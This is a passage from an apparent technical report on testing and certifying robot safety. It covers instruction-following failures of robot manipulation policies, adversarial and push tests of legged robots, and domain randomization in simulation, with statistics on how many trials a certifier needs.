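where cⱼ is 1 if the robot chose correctly under instruction j, and 0 otherwise. A robot that always picks the same object scores zero, because it is right under one instruction and wrong under the others. A chooser that picks at random without reading the instruction is right every time with probability (1/k)^k, which is 1/4 for two objects and 1/27 for three. Its average over the ten scenes is 16%.

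| | Followed every instruction | Moved the same object every time |
|---|---|---|
| Ten policies | 3.9% | 68% |
| Chooser blind to instructions | 16% | 33% |
| GPT-6 agent | 88% | 2% |

The first row covers 1,000 starting states, 100 for each policy. Li and colleagues left two of the twelve policies out of the pooled figures, one because it takes task names instead of instructions and the other because it almost never completes even its training tasks. The remaining ten did worse than chance because they favored certain objects, whereas a random chooser varies its choice. The GPT-6 agent is OpenAI's general-purpose model, which looked at the camera images and moved the robot through software tools. It followed every instruction in 44 of 50 states, so the requests were clear and physically possible. GPT-6 Astra took about 12 minutes per episode in the wider evaluation, so it is hardly a practical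 replacement for the policies.

To check whether the policies lacked the necessary skills, the researchers ran them on the ten training tasks whose movements the scenes borrow. Nine of the ten policies completed at least nine of these tasks in 70% or more of episodes. Excluding the few cases in which a policy was poor at a relevant task did not help either, as the share of states followed was then 3.1%.

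To check whether the new scenery caused the failures, they repeated the experiment on unmodified training tasks. When told to move the blue block first, five of six policies never did so in 100 runs, while π0.5 did so in 15 of 20. On a task with blocks of different sizes, eight policies were told to move the largest block first and did so in only one of 160 runs. The policies therefore failed to follow instructions even in familiar scenes.

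The training data may explain this. Each block task has one fixed goal, and its instructions all paraphrase that goal, so a policy never needed the words to choose between blocks. The demonstrations also start with the same block every time, and that block is the one the policies choose most often in all three tasks studied. Li and colleagues predicted this for the size task before they collected the data, which makes the explanation more convincing. But they did not retrain any policy on demonstrations in a different order, so the cause remains unproven.

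Two policies did follow color instructions in a scene with red, green and blue blocks. LingBot-VA obeyed all three instructions from all ten starting states, and π0.5 did so from six. Both had reportedly learned from the same demonstrations as other policies that failed, so the data did not make failure inevitable. Across all ten scenes, however, LingBot-VA followed every instruction in 17 of 100 states and π0.5 in 8. LingBot-VA's competence was general for color in that scene, but it did not extend to most requests about size or position.

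In a final experiment, a separate AI agent chose the object and a policy called DM0.5 only carried out the movement. The experiment used three scenes with ten states each. Working alone, DM0.5 had not followed every instruction in any of these states. When the agent chose the object, every instruction was followed in seven states in the first scene, six in the second and three in the third. Much of the failure therefore came from choosing the object. The experiment cannot show whether DM0.5 ignored the words or misidentified the blocks.

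More varied training does not always solve the problem. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) trained a small model, SmolVLA, to pick up one of five objects on request. It succeeded in 90% of trials when each object stayed near its usual place, but in only 2% when the objects could be anywhere on the table, even after training on 100,000 demonstrations of such random layouts. In those layouts, the arm grasped an object, requested or not, in only 12% of trials, so it had trouble with grasping as well as choosing.

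Another of their tests separates the two better. In training, each object appeared in three of five regions of the table, and the researchers then tested it in the other two. The model had seen every object and every region, but not these pairings. Success fell from 44% to 0%, while the share of trials in which the arm grasped something fell only from 57% to 31%.

### Progress since 2025

Newer models handle the LIBERO-Plus changes much better. The table compares the best model in Fei and colleagues' original test with four newer ones, described in *SimpleMemVLA* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026), *RoboSeed* (2026), *ΔWAM* (2026) and *Beyond Which* (2026).

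| Model | Original LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT (2025) | 97.1% | 69.6% |
| SimpleMemVLA | 97.5% | 78.4% |
| RoboSeed | 96.8% | 80.0% |
| ΔWAM | 98.2% | 87.8% |
| W³H-VLA, from *Beyond Which* | 98.9% | 88.2% |

The scores differ by about two points on the original tasks and by almost nineteen on the changed tasks. A buyer who saw only the original scores would have little idea which policy copes better with change. The averages also hide remaining weaknesses. ΔWAM succeeds in 96.2% of trials with a new starting pose, but in 60.9% with a changed camera and 58.4% with a changed layout.

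LIBERO-PRO remains harder, and W³H-VLA scores 62.2% on it. In *PREM*, Huang, Zhang and Xie (2026) report that π0.5 averages 25.7% when only the objects' positions change. A version of π0.5 with a visual memory reaches 43.1% under the same change, compared with 98.7% on the original tasks.

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-GAUGE*, went further by writing new tasks. Twelve models averaged 32.9% on new examples of the kinds of task in LIBERO and 7.2% on unfamiliar kinds. One of them, SimpleVLA-RL, has a reported score of 99.1% on LIBERO but scored 8.0% overall. The best, π0.5, scored 57%.

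A model's name is not enough to identify what was tested. *ΔWAM* lists two results for π0 on LIBERO-Plus, 53.6% from the original study and 69.4% from a rerun. With a changed camera, the results are 13.8% and 61.0%, respectively. For π0.5, *ΔWAM* lists 85.7% and *CogACT2* (2026) lists 84.4%. A certificate would have to name the exact trained copy of the policy, and probably the way its maker installed it. In *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a benchmark of changes to a robot's hardware setup, moving the camera lowered π0.5's success rate on one suite from 98.4% to 75.2%, while changing the table's height had little effect.

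### Training on the changes

Developers can also train a policy on the same changes that a test applies. Fei and colleagues generated more than 20,000 demonstrations with altered cameras, lighting and other features, and continued training a version of OpenVLA-OFT on them. Its LIBERO-Plus score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a changed camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a new starting pose.

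Whether the policy has only learned a longer script depends on the range of conditions the claim covers. If a customer's camera will be within the range of positions used in training, the improvement is general competence for that range. But the new score is no longer a held-out test of how the policy handles unexpected changes, because its developers chose the training data with these seven kinds of change in mind.

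Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned the policy π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus data, in which one feature changes at a time, and tested it on scenes where several features changed at once. Its score rose by 10.9 points. Training it instead on combinations of changes like those in the test raised its score by 31.8 points, with fewer demonstrations. The test scenes did not appear in the training data, so the policy had learned more than particular layouts. The test contained only 11 basic scenes, all chosen because every model had initially failed in them, so the gains may differ in size elsewhere.

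SimpleMemVLA, RoboSeed and ΔWAM did not train on the LIBERO-Plus changes, which makes their progress more convincing. But the benchmark has been public since October 2025, and developers can keep whichever design scores best on it. This can inflate their scores, just as repeated attempts at a fixed set of test scenes can.

### Failures that one demonstration can repair

A sharp drop in success does not always mean that a policy lacks the necessary skill. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, argue that a new camera angle mostly distorts the visual features that reach the rest of the network, which still "knows" how to do the task. To test this, they froze π0.5 and added a simple correction to each visual feature F:

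corrected F = (1 + γ) × F + β.

The numbers γ and β are the same for every image, and there are only about 4,000 of them, far too few to store a new set of skills. The researchers adjusted them using one human demonstration per task. The success rate at new camera angles rose from 48.5% to 87.1%, and a larger correction with 4.7 million parameters raised it to 90.8%.

This is strong evidence that the camera failures were shallow. It agrees with *MANIPSCOPE*, which found that policies can often make the movements they need but fail at an earlier step. But the repair addresses only visual changes such as viewpoint and lighting. Nobody has shown that it would make an arm follow an instruction it previously failed to follow.

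The timing of the repair matters to a certifier. A technician can fix a shallow failure during installation by recording a demonstration at each new site, and can then repeat the safety test. But if someone bumps the camera on a working day, the robot will fail before anyone can record a demonstration.

### Changes in combination

In a real building, the lighting, the camera and the objects may all differ from the test at once. Suppose that a policy always succeeds in the original scene and succeeds 80% of the time under each of two changes. If the changes do separate damage, it should succeed in about 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of trials when both occur together. Fei and colleagues checked OpenVLA-OFT against this kind of prediction, with 2,000 trials for each condition. Their measure of interaction is negative exactly when

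s(both) × s(neither) < s(first only) × s(second only),

where s is the success rate under the stated changes. They found consistently negative values, so combined changes did more harm than the separate results predicted. A policy can pass every single-change test and still do badly when the changes meet.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Xiao and colleagues vary 11 factors, which would give 2,048 combinations even if each factor were only on or off, and the factors have 268 settings in total. They therefore used two reference models to select three combinations, then tested all twelve models on those. They scored each model from 0 to 100 by the share of its normal performance that it kept. The average score was 16.5 for a combination within one broad category, such as vision, and 2.9 for one that spanned vision, spatial layout and control of the arm.

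These figures are closer to a stress test than a forecast, because Xiao and colleagues deliberately chose settings that sharply lowered both reference models' performance without reducing both to zero.

### From failed tasks to injuries

All the success rates above come from simulators and measure whether a robot completed its task. Li and colleagues state in *MANIPSCOPE* that their experiments do not establish real-world safety or reliability. *ΔWAM* includes a test on real arms, with only three trials per condition, in which π0.5's average progress on moving ingredients fell from 0.73 to 0.10 under green light.

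How a robot fails matters more for safety than how often. In eleven of the *MANIPSCOPE* scenes, the twelve policies failed 9,587 times. The robot moved a wrong object in 84.6% of these failures and moved no object in 12.4%. Moving nothing may be a safe failure, although the arm could still have swung through space where a person might stand. Picking up the wrong block is harmless, but the same mistake with medicine bottles could poison someone.

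A policy that ignores which object a person asks for may also ignore an instruction to stop. No study here tested this, but a certifier should not accept a spoken or typed command as an emergency stop unless the command can stop the robot independently of the policy.

The design of *MANIPSCOPE* can be adapted to test for harm. A certifier could draw starting states at random from the warehouse robot's operating domain and stage all four scenes from each one, using a dummy in place of the person. If the robot got all four scenes right from each of 59 independent starting states (236 runs), the certifier could conclude with 95% confidence that it fails at least one scene in no more than about 5% of states. Physical testers cannot restore a scene as exactly as a simulator can, so they would need to repeat some runs to check that the robot behaves consistently. They should also report the scenes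 with a dummy separately, since those are the scenes where a failure could injure a person in real use.

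## Stress tests of walking robots in the laboratory

A robot arm can fail at its task in many harmless ways, but a walking robot that loses its balance falls, which is hazardous and easy for testers to recognize. *On Safety Testing, Validation, and Characterization with Scenario-Sampling* (Weng, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) notes that legged robots consist mostly of metal and weigh up to 90 kg. Cutting the power makes many wheeled robots safe, but it can topple a two-legged robot in mid-step. Laboratory tests of balance count falls rather than injuries, since whether a fall hurts anyone depends on who is standing nearby.

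Researchers have usually demonstrated robots' balance informally. *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor* (Weng, Castillo and colleagues, 2023) lists pushing by hand, kicking, dragging with ropes, poking with hockey sticks and throwing yoga balls. A video of a robot surviving a kick doesn't show how hard the kick was, so another laboratory can't repeat the test. The person kicking may also have learned, without meaning to, which kicks the robot survives.

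### Measured blows to a humanoid

Weng and colleagues delivered repeatable blows to Agility Robotics' humanoid robot, Digit, with a linear impactor, a machine that injury researchers use to strike crash dummies and hockey helmets. Compressed air drives its 6.4 kg ram along a straight path, and the operator controls the ram's speed to within 0.1 m/s by setting the air pressure. The ram struck Digit from the front, about a meter above the floor, while the robot stepped in place. A loose tether kept Digit from hitting the ground, so the researchers judged falls by eye and from the robot's motion data.

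The laboratory tests measured each blow by its momentum, the ram's mass times its speed. Many simulated tests specify a force instead, but the force of a real blow also depends on how long contact lasts, which depends on how the robot gives way. So two robots hit by the same ram at the same speed can experience different forces.

Digit ran three controllers in turn: one based on a simplified physical model of walking, one that combined such a model with a learned planner, and an older version of the manufacturer's own. The testers gradually raised the pressure and stopped after two falls in a row to protect the robot. They recorded 36 impacts, between 9 and 14 for each controller. The best controller, the purely model-based one, withstood 26.4 kg·m/s, a ram speed of about 4.1 m/s. Olympic boxers' straight punches reportedly average 26.5 kg·m/s, though a padded ram differs from a fist. The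 controller's 13 impacts are too few to establish how reliably it survives such a blow.

### Falling after a gentler push

With the manufacturer's controller, Digit fell after a blow at 3.89 m/s but recovered from one at 4.23 m/s, so a harder impact did not always produce a worse outcome. With the learned planner, it recovered from a blow at 3.214 m/s and fell after one at 3.216 m/s.

Chance could explain these pairs. The researchers deliberately did not control when in Digit's step the blow landed, and a robot with one foot in the air may react differently from one with both feet down. Suppose Digit falls 50% of the time at the lower speed and 60% at the higher. Testers who tried each speed once would still see a fall at the lower speed and a recovery at the higher one in 20% of cases (0.5 × 0.4).

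Simulated trials are easy to repeat, and they show that some such patterns are real. In a 2022 study, Weng and colleagues repeatedly pushed a simulated two-legged robot, Cassie, with the same force at different walking speeds. It survived at least 100 trials when stepping in place and at 0.4 m/s, but fell in two of five trials at 0.2 m/s. A hundred trials without a fall support a failure rate below about 3%, and at that rate two or more falls in five trials would occur less than 1% of the time. The probable cause was a small sideways drift that affected which pushes Cassie could withstand. It drifted left at 0.2 m/s and right at 0.4 m/s, by less than 5 cm in ten seconds.

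A robot can also withstand a strong push but fall under a weaker one. *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing* (Weng, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) reports a condition in which a simulated Cassie robot withstood a sideways push of 20 N but fell under one of 10 N. This may be because a controller can react less stiffly to a small force than to a large one. The paper describes such cases as still rare among the best controllers.

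A robot that passes at one severity can, in rare cases, fail at a lower one, so testing only the worst case is unsound. Suppose a certifier divides the expected range of pushes into eight levels and wants 95% confidence that the robot falls at most 5% of the time at each. The robot must then withstand 59 impacts at each level, or 472 in all, without falling. Spreading just 59 impacts at random over the whole range limits only the average fall rate. A robot that falls 20% of the time at one level and never at the other seven would pass this shorter test about 22% of the time.

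There is also no universal list of the hardest pushes. Weng and colleagues proved that, averaged over every conceivable robot, no order of running the same set of tests finds failures sooner than any other. Real robots vary far less, so testers who know a type of robot can still search efficiently for its failures. But even two controllers for the robot Cassie were vulnerable to pushes from different directions. One was especially vulnerable to pushes from the rear left, so a test that concentrated on those would have been much harder for it than for the other.

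### Searching for disturbances that cause a fall

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a second neural network to make the four-legged robot ANYmal fall, instead of choosing the pushes themselves. This adversary receives information about the robot's state, responds with a sequence of small disturbances, and is rewarded during training for causing falls. The researchers limited the size of the disturbances and how quickly they could change, because they would learn nothing about the controller from an enormous shove.

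The researchers first tested a simple learned controller walking on flat ground in simulation. Four conventional tests, with pushes of up to 100 N along each axis, caused no falls in 1,000 trials. The adversary, under the same force limit, toppled the robot every time. The researchers also gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the robot with joysticks, and only three succeeded.

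The second target was a much stronger controller, which a winning team had used in the Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition run by the American defense research agency DARPA. The adversary could falsify the robot's sense of its own tilt by up to 3 degrees, alter its speed and turning commands, and push its feet with up to 15 N. Within these limits, any two kinds of disturbance combined caused a fall, but not one kind alone.

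On the real ANYmal, the researchers used only the false tilt readings and altered commands, because they could not reproduce the simulated forces accurately. The robot lost its balance on flat ground when they let the tilt error reach 3 degrees but not when they capped it at 2 degrees, as in the simulation. This is good evidence that the weakness exists outside the simulator, though the tests don't show how often the robot would fail.

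Shi and colleagues made the strong controller more robust by retraining it on its failures. They continued its training in simulation, with a 5% chance of facing the adversary instead of random disturbances. New adversaries then failed to topple it, even with tilt errors of up to 5 degrees, and it followed speed commands about as accurately as before. With the retrained controller, the real robot also kept its balance on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where it quickly lost its balance with the original controller.

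However, retraining can fix one weakness and leave a similar one in place. In another experiment, the researchers let an adversary push the simple controller toward only one side, then retrained the controller on the resulting falls. A new adversary, free to push either way, made it fall again, mostly by pushing toward the other side, so the controller's competence was still scripted for the direction of the push. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee finding every weakness. For example, they did not attack the robot's perception of the terrain.

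Controllers that don't use neural networks can have the same problem. In simulation, Shi and colleagues also toppled a four-legged robot whose controller repeatedly calculates its next movements from a physical model. A certifier therefore can't skip such tests just because engineers wrote the controller by hand.

### What random and adversarial tests measure

With d(x) again standing for the probability of x in deployment, let f(x) be the probability that a robot falls under disturbance x. A random test that samples from deployment conditions estimates

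average failure rate = the sum of d(x) × f(x) over all x.

An adversarial test searches for

worst case = the largest f(x) within the permitted limits.

A robot can have a low failure rate on average but a very high one in the worst case, as ANYmal's simple controller did. Its 1,000 trials without a fall support a failure rate below about 0.3% for pushes like those in the conventional tests, but the adversary found sequences that made it fall every time.

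| | The robot falls | The robot never falls |
|---|---|---|
| Random test | Gives an estimate of how often it falls | Gives an upper limit on the average rate |
| Adversarial test | Proves that a weakness exists | Shows that this search found none |

Random tests can easily miss failures that require a particular sequence of nudges. If a robot falls only after ten nudges in a row, each from a specific one of four directions, ten independent random nudges have a (1/4)^10 chance of producing that sequence, or about one in a million. An adversary can learn which nudge to apply next from how the robot reacts to the last one.

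But an adversary's success rate can't be used to estimate how often a robot will fall in use, because the adversary doesn't take d(x) into account. Measuring average performance can also be harder for humanoids than for factory arms. In *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query* (Weng, Capito and colleagues, 2025), an arm had an average positioning error of 0.017 mm in each of three runs of a standard test, while a humanoid's average varied substantially between runs.

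### Whether adversarial failures matter in use

A manufacturer could object that nobody in a warehouse will watch its robot's every step and time a series of nudges to topple it. If d(x) is practically zero for the sequences an adversary finds, fixing the failures they cause may waste effort or make the robot needlessly cautious.

The disturbances were at least realistic in size. When Shi and colleagues compared ANYmal's estimate of its tilt with motion-capture measurements, the error peaked at almost 3 degrees on a flat indoor floor. Such errors tend to grow on slippery or uneven ground. This evidence doesn't show that the errors occur in the damaging order, or together with the wrong commands.

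*SafeFall* (2025), a study of how to protect humanoids during falls, reports that real falls typically have several causes at once, such as sensor drift combined with a push, or a foot slipping while commands arrive late. A random test that draws each disturbance independently can make these combinations look rarer than they are. Deliberate tampering could also cause such combinations, according to *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026).

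The best evidence that these weaknesses matter comes from a humanoid that performed better on ordinary terrain after adversarial training. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, trained controllers for the Unitree G1. In simulation, controllers trained with random disturbances succeeded in 94.4% of trials under such disturbances and in none against an adversary. After adversarial training, the figures were 97.4% and 95.7%. The researchers then ran the real robot 20 times on each of five kinds of terrain, with no adversary involved:

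| Terrain | Trained on random disturbances | Trained against an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

Training against the adversary improved the robot's performance on stairs, which suggests that the adversary had not exploited only highly unusual sequences. However, any extra training may have produced some of the gain. The improved robot is also far from certifiable on this evidence, since three failures in 20 attempts on stairs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 34%.

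A certifier can test the objection in each case by replaying the adversary's sequence with small random changes in timing, direction and strength. If the robot falls only under the exact original, the failure is unlikely to happen by accident. If it falls under most of the variations, the weakness covers a wider range of conditions, and the random test should include it.

### Stress tests in 2025 and 2026

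Adversarial testing has moved from four-legged robots to humanoids. Researchers now often report results over a range of pushes, which is more informative than showing one spectacular recovery. *RecoverFormer* (2026) tested a simulated G1 humanoid with forces from 50 to 300 N in eight directions, with 200 trials per condition in the force sweep. The robot recovered in every trial at up to 100 N and in more than 68% of trials at 250 to 300 N.

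The range of push forces tested can change which controller looks best. In simulations described in *Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one controller did best under pushes of up to 150 N, the range used in training, and another did best under stronger pushes. A buyer who saw results for only one of those ranges might choose the wrong controller for the intended site.

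Other studies still summarize balance as a maximum. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) describes pushing Bolt, a small two-legged robot, more than 300 times and reports the largest push it survived in each direction. These maximums don't show whether a weaker push made it fall. *ADP* (2026) reports the largest push at which a simulated humanoid's success rate, averaged over four directions, stays above 80%. This measure is more robust than a single best result, but a certifier would also need the success rate at each weaker push.

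The quality of measurement on real robots still varies. In *Reactive Humanoid Multi-Contact Using Learned Stability Models* (2026), the researchers could not measure their pushes directly and estimated them from the robot's motion. In *Hold Before You Step* (2026), the researchers pushed by hand through a force sensor and registered their comparisons in advance. In one comparison, a humanoid held its position in 19 of 38 long pushes with the new controller, and in none of 23 with the feature under test disabled. The researchers still called this comparison inconclusive, because the duration of each push had depended on how the robot responded.

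In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, Chen and Weng (2026) used results from tests in which a pendulum struck a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot, following a draft test method from the standards body ASTM. They measured how far each blow had shifted and turned the robot once it steadied itself. Because real trials are expensive, their statistical method uses simulators to predict each result, gives more weight to the simulators that have predicted well, and calculates a range for the robot's true average. Only real outcomes count as evidence, so a poor simulator can widen the range but does not invalidate it. Testers can also check the range after every trial without losing the stated confidence.

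Across several robot and synthetic tests, the method produced a range about a third narrower than established methods did when there were 30 or fewer trials. Average performance can therefore be estimated with fewer trials, but a robot that does well on average can still fall under a narrow band of pushes.

Some researchers now try to predict falls as well as prevent them. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) describes a monitor that predicted every fall in simulated push tests and reduced the number of falls when it could intervene. How much such a warning helps people nearby depends on whether the robot has time to do something safer than fall, so a safety test would need to measure the warning time and where the robot ends up.

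## Training on randomized simulations

Many of the learned controllers in those push tests were trained to balance in a simulator whose physics varied from one copy of the robot to the next. Environment randomization, which most papers call domain randomization, means varying friction, mass, terrain and similar factors so that a policy cannot rely on any single value. It counters scripted competence because a robot that has practiced on thousands of different floors is unlikely to depend on one. But it also makes it easy to design a test that looks extremely varied yet covers only conditions the robot has already practiced.

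In 2017, Josh Tobin and colleagues randomized the appearance of simulated scenes to train networks that worked on real images. In 2018, Xue Bin Peng and colleagues randomized the physics instead, to train robot control policies.

### From the simulator to the robot

*Isaac Sim-to-Real* (Dowdy and Chagas Vaz, 2026) describes a typical training run for the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. One graphics card simulated 4,096 copies of the robot at once. Fifty times a second, a neural network received each copy's joint angles, speeds and tilt, along with a commanded walking speed, and returned a target position for each of the 12 joints. The simulator then worked out how the robot moved and calculated a reward.

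Each copy's reward was a weighted sum of points earned for matching the commanded speed, lifting its feet and keeping a regular gait, and points lost for slipping, moving jerkily or touching the ground with a thigh or calf. The heaviest penalty was for pushing a joint past its limit. A learning algorithm repeatedly adjusted the network to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Training took 5,000 rounds and about three hours. Five years earlier, *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had shown that simulating thousands of robots in parallel can cut training to minutes.

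This reward has no term for people. Such training can make a robot less likely to fall, but it gives the robot no practice avoiding someone who steps in front of it.

The physics varied between copies because the simulator drew their friction, mass and other properties at random from ranges the researchers had set. The table compares these ranges with those that *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) used to train a baseline policy for TOCABI, a 180 cm tall humanoid that weighs about 100 kg.

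| Factor | Go1 | TOCABI |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | Coefficient of 0.4 to 1.1 | 0.6 to 1.4 times the default |
| Mass of body parts | 0.8 to 1.3 times the original | 0.6 to 1.4 times the original |
| Shift in center of mass | Up to 2.5 cm either way | Up to 3 cm either way |
| Random pushes | Up to 1 m/s, every 10 to 15 seconds | Up to 0.5 m/s, every 4 seconds |
| Motor strength | Not listed | 0.8 to 1.2 times the original |
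| Delay before a command takes effect | Not listed | Up to 10 milliseconds |

Developers also make the terrain harder as the policy improves. In *PGTT*, Ntagkas, Kiourt and Chatzilygeroudis (2025) trained a four-legged robot on simulated stairs at four levels of difficulty, with steps of up to 3, 7, 10 and 13 cm. The robot moved up a level once its total reward had stopped rising and it scored at least 0.65 out of 1 for following commands to walk and to turn.

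Finally, the developers copy the network onto the real robot, usually without further training. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz kicked their Go1 three times, harder each time, and it stumbled but never fell. They did not measure the force of the kicks, and three recoveries are compatible with a fall rate as high as 63%. They also ran the policy at 100 updates a second instead of the 50 used in training because the robot walked better that way. For a certifier, this makes the deployed system different from the simulated one.

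### Why an average makes robots cautious

Write ξ for one complete set of physical values and p(ξ) for the distribution from which the simulator draws them. Training searches for the policy that maximizes

J(policy) = the average, over ξ drawn from p(ξ), of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number just below 1 that gives later rewards slightly less weight. A policy that exploits one particular floor or body weight does badly on the other draws, so its average is low. This is why randomization tends to produce general competence within the ranges.

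Maximizing the average score across simulations also has a drawback. Suppose a robot cannot tell a dry floor from an oily one. Long strides earn 10 points on a dry floor and none on an oily one, where the robot falls. Short, shuffling steps earn 6 points on either. If half the simulated floors are oily, long strides average 5 points and shuffling averages 6, so the policy learns to shuffle everywhere. If only a tenth are oily, long strides average 9, so the policy learns to take long strides everywhere and the robot falls on every oily floor.

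Training included oily floors in both cases, so a certifier cannot assume that a robot is safe in a condition just because it trained in that condition. TOCABI's baseline policy failed in 120 of 2,048 simulated runs that used the same ranges as its training.

In their review *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots*, Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2026) likewise say that randomization produces an average solution that does not suit any specific robot or environment. The width of the randomization ranges therefore matters. Cha and colleagues tried three widths for TOCABI and measured how much its forward speed differed from the commanded speed under normal conditions. The error was 0.35 m/s with narrow ranges, 0.20 m/s with medium ones and 0.27 m/s with wide ones.

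With very wide randomization ranges, a policy can become too cautious to be useful. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-legged robot weighing about 19 kg with loads of up to 20 kg and friction as low as 0.05. It learned to walk on its knees, which lowered its center of mass. The researchers counted only upright walking as success, so they recorded a success rate of 0%. But they report that walking this way kept the robot stable, so the 0% is not evidence that it would fall on anyone.

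### Measuring the robot more exactly

Developers need less randomization if they know the robot's true properties, which they can estimate from recorded movements in a process called system identification. *Towards bridging the gap* (Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter, 2025) presents one such method, PACE, which needs only about 20 seconds of recordings from the robot's joint sensors.

The researchers hang the robot in the air and swing all its joints back and forth at increasing speed. They then replay the same commands in 4,096 simulated copies, each with different guesses for the robot's properties, and search for the guesses that minimize

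error = (1/k) × the sum over k moments of (real joint angles − simulated joint angles)².

Each joint has four unknowns: inertia, damping, friction and a constant error in its angle reading. A single unknown delay applies to the whole robot, so a robot with n joints has 4n + 1 unknowns, or 49 for a typical four-legged robot with 12 joints. The search takes 10 to 24 hours on one graphics card.

Bjelonic and colleagues then trained policies without randomizing any of these properties, though they still varied the pushes, floor friction and terrain. On the four-legged robot ANYmal, a policy trained without a model of the motors failed to walk forward, and a crane had to catch the robot. The PACE policy walked at about 0.85 m/s. So did a policy trained with a neural-network model of the motors, but that model takes more data to build.

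ANYmal also used less energy with the PACE policy. Its cost of transport, the energy used per unit of weight and distance, was 1.27, compared with 1.86 in an earlier study. The researchers attribute this 32% reduction largely to the straighter-legged gait that exact modeling allows. But the earlier study used an older version of the robot on a day that was 16°C warmer, so the method may not explain the whole reduction.

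A policy trained this way depends on the measurements staying accurate. Bjelonic and colleagues list temperature and aging among the things that change a robot's effective properties. A certificate for such a policy would need to state how often to repeat the measurements, just as a certificate for a robot that detects vests would include the vest rule.

### Estimating conditions while walking

If the robot in the two-floor example could tell the floors apart, it could stride on dry floors and shuffle on oily ones. With equal numbers of each, it would average 8 points instead of 6. A walking robot has no friction sensor, but a slipping foot affects its joint movements and tilt. A network can learn to infer the floor's condition from the last few moments of those measurements.

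*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) combines a base policy that walks with an adaptation module that estimates the conditions. Because an adaptive policy can adjust its gait, developers can randomize the simulated conditions over wider ranges. *LocoFormer* (2025) trains a model to control robots with many different body shapes, and uses much wider ranges than usual "so that the model learns to adapt."

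Dai and colleagues compared these approaches on their two-legged robot with a 15 kg load, and separately on a slippery floor with a friction coefficient of 0.25. Only the wide training ranges included these conditions, as the narrow ranges covered loads of up to 3 kg and friction of 0.4 to 1.2. They trained the policies in one simulator and tested each in another on 100 ten-second stretches of walking. The table gives each method's success rate, averaged over three trained copies.

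| Training method | 15 kg load | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow ranges | 3% | 54% |
| Wide ranges | 0% (crouched) | 0% (crouched) |
| Wide ranges with online adaptation | 70% | 95% |
| System identification | 96% | 0% |
| Learned model of the test condition | 97% | 99% |

System identification did very well with the load but failed completely on the slippery floor, because it had estimated the friction as 0.89. A developer who trusted that estimate would have had no warning of the failure. The system identification procedure used here was simpler than PACE, and PACE does not measure the floor. Online adaptation handled both conditions, but its success rate with the load varied widely across the three trained copies (standard deviation 26 percentage points).

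The last row is Dai and colleagues' own method. They collected about half an hour of data in the test condition, used it to adapt a neural network that predicts how the robot moves, and continued training the policy inside that network. Unlike the other three methods, this one and system identification used data from the condition in which they were tested, so their scores show how well a robot can be prepared for a known condition, not how well it handles an unexpected one.

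On the real robot, the policy trained on narrow ranges failed all five trials with the load and all five on an oiled surface. After adaptation, the robot succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on the oiled surface. Even five successes in five trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

Adaptive policies, unlike fixed ones, also need tests in which conditions change in the middle of a walk. A robot that steps from a dry floor onto an oily one is most likely to fall in its first steps, whereas after ten seconds it has had time to adjust.

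### Variety inside the training ranges

A certifier might test a walking robot on 1,000 simulated floors, each with a new random combination of friction, load and slope. If the developer drew the training floors from the same ranges, this is not a held-out test, because the policy has already practiced on similar floors throughout those ranges. Adding more variations does not change this. *Multi-Embodiment Locomotion at Scale with extreme Embodiment Randomization* (2025) describes training runs with up to 10 million simulated bodies, and a test on 10 million more from the same generator would still cover only the kinds of body that it can produce.

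Such a test is valid evidence for a limited claim: that the robot copes, in the simulator, with conditions inside the ranges. The certifier then has to ask how often real conditions fall inside them. Suppose that ten factors vary independently in deployment, and each is inside its training range 90% of the time. All ten are inside at once with probability

0.9 × 0.9 × … × 0.9 = 0.9^10 ≈ 0.35.

So in 65% of real situations, at least one factor is outside its range, even though each range looks generous on its own. Ten factors is a modest number, given that the simulated robots in *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (2026) have between 8 and 36 randomized properties each.

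| Number of factors | All inside, if each is inside 90% of the time | All inside, if each is inside 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 43% | 92% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 36 | 2% | 70% |

These figures are not failure rates, because a robot slightly outside one range may still walk well. Real factors are also seldom independent. If several factors fall outside their ranges on the same few days, as many as 90% of situations could be fully covered. But testing inside the ranges sets no upper bound on the failure rate in the remaining situations, just as trials with people in vests set none for people without them.

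### Tests outside the training ranges

The most revealing test withholds a whole factor, so that the policy meets something that never varied in training. Cha and colleagues did this in simulation by adding springs to TOCABI's joints, which no training run had included. They tested three trained copies of the baseline policy at a commanded speed of 0.8 m/s. The robot collapsed under two of them, which is an unsafe failure for a 100 kg humanoid, and stayed where it was under the third, which might be a safe one.

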